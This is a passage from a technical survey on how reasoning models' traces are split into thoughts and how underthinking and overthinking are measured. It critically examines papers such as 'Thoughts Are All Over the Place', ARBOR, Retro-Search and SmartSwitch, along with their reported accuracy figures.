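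In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) split traces into steps at blank lines and found that an existing reward model only weakly distinguished R1's traces from those of a Gemini model. One part of their own reward compares step $t$ of the trace with step $t$ of the reply to the user, which assumes that both have the same number of steps. That assumption is unlikely to hold when a trace has hundreds of steps and the reply has ten. Even so, a model trained on 1,000 traces chosen with the reward scored 84.8% on MATH-500, against 78.8% for one trained on 1,000 traces chosen by people. Other parts of the reward score the logic of each step and the strategy of the whole trace, and these may make up for the poor matching.

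*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) places boundaries where a language model's verdict on the reasoning steps changes. The language model first divides the trace into small steps. If the final answer is right, it looks for acknowledged errors, using cues such as "wait" or "I made a mistake", then finds the step that caused the error and judges the steps in between. Neighboring steps with the same verdict are merged into one unit, which gets a single reward. (The paper calls this unit a thought, though it can contain several approaches if all of them are sound.) A "wait" that doesn't signal an error creates no boundary. Merging also prevents the model being trained from getting more reward by repeating a good step.

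*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels long traces in larger units for a test called DeltaBench. GPT-4 grouped steps separated by blank lines into sections, on average 16 per trace, and annotators then marked errors in 1,236 traces. The best model at finding the faulty sections, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of only 40.8%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had 29.2%. The annotators also marked the step at which a new strategy begins. Those labels could be used to measure the precision and recall of a marker rule, at least where only a new approach counts as a new thought.

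### What a boundary error does to a score

If a rule that ignores "wait" divides the trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the first thought runs from the opening to "53 − 6 = 47" and ends in the right answer. A single score for this thought will probably be high, and the double counting in the middle gets the same reward as the correction. Thoughts that mix good and bad steps are also hard to label. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two steps at a time because four steps can combine good, bad and neutral labels in too many ways for a clear rule.

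If the rule does cut at "wait", the second method, counting the numbers that aren't divisible by 3 or 5, is split into two pieces. The first piece ends in the wrong answer, 52, and a judge who sees only that piece may reject the method, though it needs just a small repair. The other piece starts with the repair and makes little sense without the method.

False cuts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good pieces, and its errors are independent, a sound trace cut into 16 pieces passes with no false rejections 72% of the time. With 35 pieces the figure is 49%, and with 469 it is below 0.01%. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* formalizes this argument by showing that, under mild assumptions, the error of a process reward model grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while that of an outcome reward model stays within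 a fixed bound.

Some methods take the scorer's input at the boundary, so a cut in the wrong place changes what is scored. *TrajSelector* (2025), for example, uses the hidden state at the last token of each step. Zhang and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of a chunk. It was 5 points lower when they read the hidden state 95% of the way through the chunk, and 10 points lower at the halfway point.

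Attribution-based scores also depend on where the segment boundaries fall. A segment with token attributions of −2, −1, +2 and +2 has a low consistency because an error and its correction largely cancel out. If a "Wait" in the middle splits it in two, each half has a consistency of 1, and Wang and colleagues' filter would discard both.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cuts reasoning into steps at arbitrary token-based boundaries, but its reward makes their placement matter less than it would if each piece earned a separate score. A step earns a positive reward only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above every earlier level. These rewards add up to the total rise in confidence from the start to its highest level, so cutting a step in two adds nothing unless confidence at the new cut is higher than at every existing one.

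Markers are inconvenient for some purposes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first divided traces only at "Alternatively", because they found "Wait" too frequent and ambiguous. A wrong first piece usually led to a wrong final answer, so they wanted to score 64 first pieces per question and continue only the best. But "Alternatively" might come late or never, so they ended each first piece at 512 tokens instead. This still reduced sampling computation by up to 70% without losing accuracy, so ranking traces by how they begin evidently doesn't require knowing exactly where the first thought ends.

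*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes judging only the reasoning that still stands after the model has withdrawn part of it. In the invented trace, once the model says it counted 15 twice, 47 would replace the total of 53. This would avoid punishing a model for an error it has corrected, no matter where the trace is split. But a program would have to work out which earlier claims each correction withdraws, and the word "wait" doesn't identify them.

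## Measuring underthinking

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, published in January 2025 by a team from Tencent and two Chinese universities, introduced the idea that reasoning models give up good approaches too early, which the team called underthinking. Showing underthinking requires showing that the abandoned thought was good and that the model could have finished it. Counting switches between thoughts isn't enough, because a model should drop bad ideas.

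### More switching in wrong answers

The team tested QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier preview of R1 on problems from MATH500, AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They left the preview out of the GPQA tests because DeepSeek's website limited it to 50 messages a day. MATH500 problems are graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, and every model used more thoughts as the grade went up. For the later measurements, the team reduced MATH500 to its grade 5 problems, a subset they call MATH500-Hard.

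On AIME 2024, the models' wrong answers had on average 225% more tokens than their right ones and 418% more switches of thought. The extra length alone doesn't explain the extra switches, and the average thought in a wrong answer must have been roughly a third shorter than in a right one. Two ordinary language models showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

These counts depend on the boundaries that Llama-3.3-70B accepted, and nobody has published an error rate for those. But the association between switching and failure looks real, because a factor of five is large and *Know When to Stop* (2026) found a similar difference with another method. It counted explicit announcements such as "let me try another way", which were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones.

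### Was the abandoned thought any good?

A model might switch thoughts often because it drops good ideas, or because it doesn't understand the problem and has only bad ones. To tell these apart, the team had two other models, distilled from R1 and with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, judge every thought in the wrong answers. Each received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, with instructions to check the thought, carry it through without deviating if it could lead to that answer, and give a confidence score of up to 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one of the two models gave it a 2.

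By this test, more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. In more than half of them, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. Correct thoughts were often among the first few.

In the team's check on the last thoughts of 90 AIME responses, the judge accepted 82.9% of the correct thoughts but also 10 of the 55 incorrect ones (18.2%). That is a high rate for this purpose, because a wrong answer gives the judge many chances to make the mistake. If it wrongly accepted 18% of bad thoughts, independently of one another, then a response with six bad thoughts and no good ones would still contain an accepted thought 70% of the time:

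$$1 - \left(\tfrac{45}{55}\right)^6 \approx 0.70$$

The paper prints one QwQ response that has 25 thoughts, so the judge's errors could in principle produce the 70% figure without any underthinking.

The same error rates also affect the share of thoughts that are correct. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of all thoughts, the true share $p$ would be

$$p = \frac{a - 0.182}{0.829 - 0.182}$$

If the judge accepted 25% of thoughts, only about 11% would be correct, and if it accepted 10%, the estimate would be negative. A negative share is impossible, so where the judge accepts so few ordinary thoughts, it must be stricter on them than it was in the check. Its errors probably also cluster by problem, which would make the 70% figure less likely to arise by chance.

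The check can't settle this because last thoughts normally end in an answer, which the judge can compare with the correct answer it has been given. An abandoned thought often has no answer to compare, so the judge has to guess where the reasoning would have gone, and knowing the correct answer probably makes a vague beginning look better than it is. The team shortened the correct thoughts at random so that both groups averaged 278 tokens, which removes length as a clue but doesn't make the thoughts resemble abandoned ones. A better check would use thoughts from the middle of traces and have people decide which of them could have worked.

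### The underthinking score

The team turned these judgments into a score for a model on a test. It covers only the $N$ responses that ended in a wrong answer:

$$\xi_{UT} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \cdots + u_N}{N}, \qquad u_i = 1 - \frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of response $i$, $T_i$ is its length in tokens, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If no thought is correct, $\hat{T}_i$ equals $T_i$ and the response contributes zero, because the team treats such a failure as a lack of understanding.

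Their worked case is the QwQ response with 25 thoughts. The problem gives two equations, and the first thought recognizes that they look like ellipses centered at (0,0) and (20,11). Setting the two expressions equal would have been a valid way to continue. QwQ instead moved on to other approaches, wrote about 7,270 more tokens, and ended with a guess. The first thought ends at token 411 of 7,681, so the response scores

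$$1 - \frac{411}{7681} = 0.946$$

The table shows the published results, with scores multiplied by 100. The numbers of wrong answers follow from the accuracies and the test set sizes (134 problems for MATH500-Hard, 198 for GPQA Diamond and 30 for AIME 2024).

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500-Hard | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 21 | 58.2 |
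| MATH500-Hard | R1 preview | 83.6% | 22 | 61.5 |
| MATH500-Hard | R1 | 92.5% | 10 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 80 | 48.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | R1 | 73.2% | 53 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | R1 preview | 46.7% | 16 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | R1 | 73.3% | 8 | 37.0 |

R1 is more accurate than QwQ on all three tests. Its underthinking score is higher than QwQ's on MATH500-Hard and GPQA but much lower on AIME. The paper suggests that R1 writes longer, less effective reasoning when it is uncertain, and that its training may suit AIME problems better.

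I doubt these differences need an explanation. R1's AIME score is an average over eight responses, so a single response that went from 0 to 0.95 would raise it by 12 points.

A second version of the score provides a way to check. For their later experiments, the team sampled 32 responses to each problem and averaged the score over all of them, with zero for every correct response:

$$\xi_{wUT} = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{i=1}^{32} \xi_{UT}(s_i)$$

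This weighted score equals the share of wrong responses multiplied by their average underthinking score, so dividing it by that share recovers the original score, now measured on many more responses.

| Model and test | Accuracy, 32 samples | Weighted score | Score per wrong response | Score in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, MATH500-Hard | 83.1% | 11.7 | 69 | 58.2 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 25.1 | 59 | 48.3 |
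| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 40.6 | 66 | 65.0 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 14.6 | 56 | 37.0 |

On GPQA, the two measurements of QwQ differ by 11 points, as much as QwQ and R1 differ in the first table. On AIME, R1 still has the lower score, but the gap shrinks from 28 points to 10. The sampling settings may have differed between the two experiments, so the second set of numbers isn't simply a correction of the first. But the first table is too noisy to rank the models.

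A problem with the weighted score is that it falls whenever accuracy rises. Penalizing words that announce a switch lowered QwQ's weighted score on AIME from 40.6 to 35.8, but it also raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%, and the score per wrong response hardly moved (from 66 to 64). The model gave fewer wrong answers, but those contained nearly as much apparent underthinking as before.

A low score is also ambiguous in either version, because a model scores zero both when it never produces a promising thought and when it produces one and pursues it to the end.

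### The score depends on where the cuts fall

Suppose a failed trace has 6,000 tokens, and the first correct thought ends at token 1,800. Its underthinking score is 1 − 1,800/6,000, or 0.70. A rule that splits the trace more finely might end that thought at token 600, where the model wrote "Wait" before a quick check. If the judge marks the shorter thought correct, the same trace scores 0.90.

The judge might also reject the shorter piece, since 600 tokens give it less evidence and it is instructed not to force an answer if it is unsure. If it then accepts the next piece, which ends at token 1,800, the score is 0.70 again. If it accepts none of the fragments, the score is zero. So a finer rule can raise or lower the score, depending on how the judge handles fragments.

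A more basic problem is that false cuts can raise the score even when the model never changes its approach, because everything after the first correct thought counts as wasted. Suppose a model uses one sound method throughout a 5,000-token trace and makes an arithmetic slip in the last line. The trace scores zero if it is treated as a single thought, but 0.80 if there is a false cut at token 1,000. This can distort comparisons between models, because some use "wait" and "but" as filler more than others.

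Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, use a simpler measure that needs no judge. They have a language model divide the trace into $M$ thoughts and count those shorter than $L$ tokens:

$$UF_L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|T_i| < L\,\big]$$

With $L$ = 100, the number of short thoughts rose with problem difficulty on MATH-500 and was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. All six models tested on AIME 2024 had such thoughts. QwQ-32B had the most, and the smallest model did worst among those distilled from R1.

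This count measures short thoughts rather than underthinking in the usual sense, because it doesn't test whether a thought was promising. A model that spends 80 tokens on an idea, finds a contradiction and moves on has done well, but the count still goes up by one. The count also grows with the length of the trace, so a model that writes twice as much in the same style gets twice the count. It is also at least as sensitive as the underthinking score to where the trace is divided into thoughts. A thought of 180 tokens is too long to count, but a false boundary in the middle would split it into two that count. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an R1 response that has 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each, most of which would presumably be too long to count under a threshold of 100 tokens.

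Peng and colleagues look instead at the rank of the first correct thought, meaning its position among the thoughts in the trace. They plot it for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500 and for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, and report that a thought capable of leading to the right answer often appears early, with many more switches after it. An advantage of the rank over the score is that it doesn't depend on how many tokens follow. But extra cuts before the first correct thought still change the rank, so a third thought can become a fifth.

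### Hard problems could cause both

Even if the boundaries and the judge were perfect, researchers would still have to show that switching does harm. The text of *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* is a little inconsistent about this. It says that wrong answers are longer "due to" more frequent switching, while the abstract of the conference version says only that switching correlates with incorrect responses.

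Problem difficulty alone could produce the correlation between switching and wrong answers. Suppose a model tries an easy problem ten times and gets it right nine times, with three switches per trace. It tries a hard problem ten times and gets it right once, with twelve switches per trace. Switching makes no difference on either problem, but the ten right answers average 3.9 switches and the ten wrong ones average 11.1, which is 185% more.

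The obvious remedy is to compare traces for the same problem. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they sampled throughout reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labeled whether each trace changed strategy partway through. Among 80,000 MATH-500 traces sampled at one temperature, those with a change of strategy were 11.8 percentage points less accurate than the rest, but the gap was only about 6.2 points after controlling for the problem and the stage of training. When traces from four temperatures were combined, the same controls reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3.

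So about half of the gap came from differences between the problems, at least for this model. Switching may not have caused the other half either, since an error in a trace can lead the model to try something else. The study also differs a good deal from the work on underthinking. Only 2 to 3% of the mathematics traces contained a change of strategy, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro didn't assess whether the old strategy was any good. On cryptic crosswords, where solving a clue often requires changing one's reading of it, the effect had no consistent direction.

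Switching thoughts less often isn't reliably better. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) represents traces as trees and identifies the parts that most distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Both too much branching and too little were common patterns in wrong answers. In traces with too little, the model followed a nearly straight line to its answer.

### Could the model have finished the thought?

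The judge's verdict in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* shows at most that some model could get from the thought to the answer. The smaller of the two judge models solves 61.4% of AIME 2024 problems on its own, compared with 38.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview, so it may solve a problem without help from the thought and still attribute the solution to it. QwQ may also have abandoned its thought about ellipses because it couldn't do the algebra that came next, in which case switching was reasonable.

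To find out, one should let the same model continue from the end of the thought without switching, and compare the result with its normal success rate on the problem:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{right} \mid q, T_i, \text{no switch}) - P(\text{right} \mid q)$$

If 12 of 20 such rollouts succeed, but so do 11 of 20 fresh attempts, the thought contributed almost nothing, even if its success rate looks promising on its own. Deciding whether the switch was a mistake requires comparing the original 20 rollouts with rollouts in which the model makes the switch.

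To make a model finish a thought, Peng and colleagues suppress switching words and give the model only the question and that thought. Four models each produced 1,051 traces on olympiad-style problems, with 13 to 15 thoughts per trace. After they removed overly long examples, 11.6% to 13.8% of the thoughts had led to the correct answer.

This is better evidence than a judge's opinion because the model did finish these thoughts. The share is also much smaller than one might expect if models constantly abandon good ideas. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a thought that relies on an earlier result is harder to finish without the earlier text. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the rejected thoughts and rated about 8% of them potentially viable. Correcting for that would raise the total to roughly 20%.

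However, the continuations aren't compared with a baseline of fresh attempts, so some of the successful thoughts may have contributed nothing. The traces also include some that ended in the right answer, where leaving a good thought used extra tokens but didn't prevent a solution. The continuations took between 45 and 105 million tokens per model, and a baseline would add to that.

### Puzzles where a program can check

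In some puzzles, unlike most mathematics problems, a program can determine whether an unfinished approach could still succeed. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds: logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, the 24 Game (combining given numbers to make 24), and planning tasks in which each action has preconditions. A language model converts every step of a trace into a formal operation, such as assuming a hypothesis or rejecting it. An ordinary program then builds a tree of what the reasoning model has established so far and computes whether a correct solution is still reachable from each branch.

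This makes it possible to distinguish between switches that look the same in the text. In one example, Qwen3-8B splits a logic puzzle into two cases. At step 86 it leaves the second case, which could still lead to the solution. At step 113 it leaves the first case after finding a contradiction. Both steps contain a switching word, but only step 86 is underthinking. Across the traces, half of the steps flagged by a search for switching words had left a branch that could no longer lead to the solution.

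Li and colleagues then compared traces of the same length on the same kind of task. They report odds ratios, where 1 means that traces with and without the failure are equally likely to end in a wrong answer.

| What the model does | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Tokens spent as a result (median share of the trace) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a hypothesis that could still work | 1.07 | 20.8% |
| Drops a subgoal that it could still achieve | 1.24 | 46.7% |
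| Derives something its established results don't permit | 2.90 | 2.6% |
| Commits to an answer that its own results or the task contradict | 10.12 | 4.9% |

If comparable traces end in a wrong answer 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.24 raises that to about 45%, and 1.07 raises it to less than 42%. Mistaken deductions have a much larger effect. Li and colleagues conclude that underthinking mostly wastes tokens. The model usually still reaches the answer, either by another route or by returning to the abandoned branch. It returned in between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the task.

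This is the most direct test of the causal claim so far, and it goes against the strong version of that claim. I wouldn't treat it as decisive. A model can only abandon a good branch if it found one, and traces that find good branches are presumably more likely to end well, which could hide some real harm. Comparing traces of equal length could hide more, because abandoning a good branch would hurt a model with a token limit by sending it on a long detour. The labels for underthinking are also the weakest in the study. Expert annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as underthinking, compared with 78% of those it flagged as unsupported deductions. For underthinking, a plain search for switching words reached 27%.

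The results also cover only one 8-billion-parameter model on puzzles with a finite number of possibilities. An abandoned idea may be harder to find again in a difficult geometry problem than in these puzzles. The measurements of underthinking in this section come from models released in 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for newer ones, many of which have full traces that outsiders can't see.

### Underthinking and overthinking

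Overthinking is the opposite problem, in which a model continues after the answer is settled. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* associates it with simple problems and underthinking with difficult ones. Overthinking is also easier to measure, because nobody has to judge whether an unfinished idea was promising. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds the earliest step at which a model, if asked, would already give its eventual final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports substantial overthinking in all six models it tests. One of its measures of overthinking averages 78.8% on MATH500 and 61.4% on the harder GPQA Diamond, which fits the association with easier problems.

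Underthinking and overthinking overlap when a model finds the right answer but then rejects it or reaches the token limit before giving it. Peng and colleagues print a trace in which Qwen3-8B looks for three coefficients, $p$, $q$ and $r$, that make one polynomial a factor of another. The correct values are 6, 31 and −1. The model is testing $p = 6$ by its third thought and checking all three correct values in its tenth. It then repeatedly questions them, tries other methods, and reaches the limit of 14,336 tokens without giving an answer. One could call this underthinking, since the model didn't stay with a good approach, or overthinking, since it already had the solution.

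Li and colleagues count starting a new search after reaching a complete, correct solution as underthinking, although they note that other researchers call it overthinking. Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces, depending on the task, had contained a correct solution at some point. Most traces that continue searching after finding a correct solution still end correctly, because the model usually gives the solution it found. Wang and colleagues found that segments after the first correct answer can still be important, but their finding comes from traces that ended correctly, so it doesn't help explain the failed ones.

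A model can also fail by switching thoughts too rarely. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on puzzles of increasing complexity. On the hardest puzzles, the traces contained no correct solutions, and the model often settled on an early wrong one and spent its remaining tokens on it. Such a trace would get an underthinking score of zero if the judge accepted none of its thoughts.

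## Discouraging early switches of thought

If a model gives up good lines of reasoning too early, making it stay with them longer should help it solve more problems. The simplest way is to make the words that mark a switch less likely, which doesn't require training the model or judging the current thought. Other methods first check whether that thought could have led to the answer.

### The thought switching penalty

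As a remedy for underthinking, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* proposes a thought switching penalty, or TIP. The software subtracts a number $\alpha$ from the logits of switching tokens, such as "alternatively", during the first $\beta$ tokens of each thought:

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

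Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, $\hat{V}$ is the set of switching tokens, and $\Psi$ is the position where the current thought began. After $\beta$ tokens, the logits return to normal until the next thought restarts the count.

If the switching tokens have a combined probability of $p$, the penalty changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\alpha}}{p\,e^{-\alpha} + 1 - p}$$

With $\alpha$ = 3, a marker's probability falls from 0.50 to about 0.05, or from 0.90 to 0.31, so the model can still switch early when the marker starts out very likely. With $\alpha$ = 10, even a probability of 0.90 falls below 0.001, which effectively bans the marker.

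A mild penalty has a large effect over a whole thought. Suppose that, without the penalty, a model opens one paragraph in ten with "Alternatively", and its paragraphs are about 28 tokens long, so 21 of them start within a 600-token window. A penalty of $\alpha$ = 3 lowers the chance of at least one switch in that window from 89% to 11%.

The team chose the two values by testing QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. The table gives its accuracy.

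| Window ($\beta$) | $\alpha$ = 3 | $\alpha$ = 5 | $\alpha$ = 10 | $\alpha$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 35.2% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 39.4% |
| 400 tokens | 39.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 38.4% |
| 500 tokens | 38.5% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| 600 tokens | 39.8% | 39.4% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 tokens | 37.1% | 39.4% | 39.0% | 38.3% |

The best result came from $\alpha$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 600, and the team used these values from then on, but the grid gives only weak grounds for preferring them. All the scores but the lowest lie within 3 points of one another, and extending the best window by 100 tokens lowered the score by 2.7 points, which looks more like noise than an effect of the window. The grid also has no entry for QwQ without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much TIP helped on these problems.

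The main tests do include that comparison, with 32 responses to each problem.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Accuracy with TIP | Switching tokens per response | Switching tokens with TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, MATH500-Hard | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 32B distilled from R1, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
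| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but only QwQ's gain on AIME is large. QwQ gave 56 more right answers out of 960, which is unlikely to be chance. R1's gain of ten answers out of 960 could easily be chance. QwQ also solved a wider range of problems with the penalty. Its probability of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose from 62.7% to 74.0%, while R1's stayed at 89.8%.

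The team attributes the gains to models exploring each thought more thoroughly under the penalty. The counts of switching tokens don't fit this explanation very well. QwQ's large gain on AIME came with only 14% fewer switching tokens, while in the other four rows the tokens fell by 45 to 65% and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Which switches disappear may matter more than how many, but the counts can't show that.

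Limiting the penalty to a 600-token window seems to have made little difference for QwQ. With TIP, its switching tokens on AIME were 516 tokens apart on average. If each one starts a new window, the penalty was probably active for most of the trace.

TIP also improved accuracy when combined with voting. Without TIP, taking the most common of four answers raised QwQ's AIME accuracy from 38.4% to 43.7%, about what TIP achieved with a single answer. With both, accuracy reached 51.4%.

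The team also tried prompting R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.4%, and the number of switching tokens fell only from 13.8 to 12.0. But the prompt also included instructions to respond briefly and use a single thought process, so it wasn't a clean test of whether a model can follow an instruction to persist.

### Later tests, and a complete ban

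In 2026, Peng and colleagues compared TIP with their own method, SteadyThought, on four other models. They also tested NOWAIT, an earlier method that lowers the logits of reflection words such as "wait" so far that the words almost never appear in the trace. The averages below cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and LiveCode, a set of 400 programming problems.

| Model | AIME, unchanged | AIME, TIP | AIME, NOWAIT | Average accuracy, TIP | Average accuracy, NOWAIT | Average tokens, TIP | Average tokens, NOWAIT |
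|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | +0.50 points | −2.98 points | −1.3% | −42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | +1.75 points | +0.87 points | −1.2% | −22.2% |
| 14B distilled | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | +1.20 points | −3.85 points | −0.1% | −25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | +0.05 points | +0.80 points | +0.8% | −17.7% |

TIP had a much smaller effect here than on QwQ. Its average gains were between 0.05 and 1.75 points, it lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 3.8 points, and it hardly changed the length of responses. Peng and colleagues don't give their values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and values tuned on QwQ may not suit Qwen3. The drop on AIME is only nine answers out of 240, so it is weak evidence that TIP harms Qwen3-8B.

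The gain of 1.75 points for the same model is no more reliable. It comes entirely from LiveCode, where TIP raised accuracy from 71.8% to 81.1% with almost no change in length. NOWAIT raised the same score by 8.5 points, SteadyThought by 11.4, and a method that steers the model's hidden states by 11.6. Since such different methods all helped by about the same amount, the baseline score may have been unusually low.

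The evidence agrees on one result, the effect of TIP on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang and colleagues measured a rise of 2.4 points on AIME 2024, from 28.9% to 31.3%, close to the 2.9 points Peng and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues ran TIP together with the persistence prompt that had not helped R1, so they may have understated TIP's effect.

NOWAIT saves far more tokens but can lower accuracy on hard problems. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model lost 11.2 points on AIME, or 27 answers out of 240, which is too many to attribute to chance. Banning "wait" presumably removes some of the checks that catch a model's mistakes. However, Qwen3-32B lost no accuracy, and the ban was nearly harmless outside mathematics. On tests of multistep stories, common sense and medical knowledge, NOWAIT cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's tokens by 62% and Qwen3-8B's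 by 36%, and average accuracy rose slightly for both.

### Retro-Search: revising traces before training

Retro-Search changes the traces a model learns from, not how the model samples. Lu and colleagues start with a trace that ends in the right answer and go to the end of its first thought, just before the model switched. A revising model continues from there, with all transition keywords forbidden for one step. After that step, it can generate any text, including "Wait". Lu and colleagues sample two such rollouts and compare the better one with the rest of the original trace.

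They score each path by its first step $s_i$:

$$V(s_i, a^*) = \gamma^{N-i} R(a(s_i), a^*)$$

$N$ is the number of the last step, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $R$ is 1 if the path from $s_i$ reaches it and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each further step lowers the value by a tenth. If a rollout reaches the right answer in 5 more steps and the original needs 12, their values are 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and 0.9¹² = 0.28, so the rollout replaces the rest of the original. The search then moves on to the next thought in the revised trace. If the rollout is wrong or takes longer, the original switch stays.

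Any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives the same outcome, because every original path already ends in the right answer and a rollout beats it only if it is also right and has fewer steps. The rule therefore favors short solutions, whether they are shorter because they finish an abandoned idea or because they skip an unnecessary check. Steps end at blank lines, so a path with fewer but longer paragraphs also wins. The rule never corrects a failed trace, which is the only kind of trace where underthinking could have caused a wrong answer.

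Lu and colleagues used the method in two ways. In self-revision, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 revised its own traces. In weak-to-strong revision, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model revised traces by R1 itself, which is about 20 times larger. They started weak-to-strong revision at one random point in each trace because searching every trace from its beginning would have taken too much compute.

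The table compares models trained on the original and the revised traces. Accuracies are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Model trained | Traces | Greedy accuracy | Greedy tokens | Sampled accuracy | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B distilled, self-revised | 49.7% → 51.7% | 14,365 → 11,050 | 55.4% → 55.8% | 8,959 → 8,263 |
| 7B distilled | Its own, self-revised | 67.7% → 69.5% | 8,977 → 7,295 | 71.3% → 70.6% | 6,341 → 5,406 |
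| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1, revised by 32B | 51.5% → 55.3% | 14,302 → 13,569 | 58.4% → 57.8% | 9,824 → 8,940 |
| 7B distilled | R1, revised by 32B | 68.4% → 70.8% | 9,418 → 8,800 | 71.7% → 73.1% | 7,172 → 6,535 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1, revised by 32B | 76.2% → 74.6% | 7,074 → 6,809 | 75.6% → 77.5% | 6,676 → 5,923 |
| 32B distilled | R1, revised by 32B | 80.4% → 79.9% | 6,470 → 6,091 | 79.8% → 81.0% | 6,164 → 5,301 |

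Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons. Accuracy rose in eight and fell in four, including greedy decoding with both of the 32-billion-parameter models.

The main reported result for self-revision is a 7.7% relative gain in accuracy, with responses 31.2% shorter. With greedy decoding, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 64.5% before further training to 69.5% after training on its own revised traces. Training on its unrevised traces raised accuracy to 67.7%, so revision accounts for only 1.8 of the 5 points gained. With sampling, accuracy was 71.0% before training and 70.6% after training on revised traces.

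The weak-to-strong gains come mostly from easy problems. With sampling, all four models scored between 7 and 12 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when they learned from revised traces. On AIME 2024, two scored higher and two scored lower. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model rose from 83.0% to 94.6% on GSM8K, while its average over the other six tests fell from 79.3% to 78.8%. One would expect this pattern if revision mainly removed needless checking, but not if it mainly taught models to persist with good ideas on hard problems.

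Choosing short traces takes less work than revising them. Lu and colleagues sampled eight traces per question, kept the shortest, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those. The model scored 50.3% with greedy decoding and 54.6% with sampling, 1.4 and 1.2 points below the same model trained on self-revised traces. Revision therefore seems to have a benefit beyond that of selecting for length, though the margin is small.

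The trained models also adopted the change in style only partly. Self-revision cut transition keywords in the training traces by 62%, from 85.9 to 32.7 per trace, but keywords in the trained Qwen model's traces fell by only 20%. With R1's traces, the reductions were 71% in the training traces and 12% in the trained model's.

### SmartSwitch: interrupting the model at a switch

SmartSwitch is designed to catch bad switches of thought while the model is writing. A program checks the output for a list of phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Let me try another approach". The list doesn't include a plain "Wait". When a listed phrase appears, a separate process reward model scores the thought that has just ended. If the score is above 0.7, the program replaces the phrase with a short text that begins with "Wait", says the idea seems promising, and tells the model to explore it thoroughly. The model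 then continues from there. The program interrupts it at most three times per problem.

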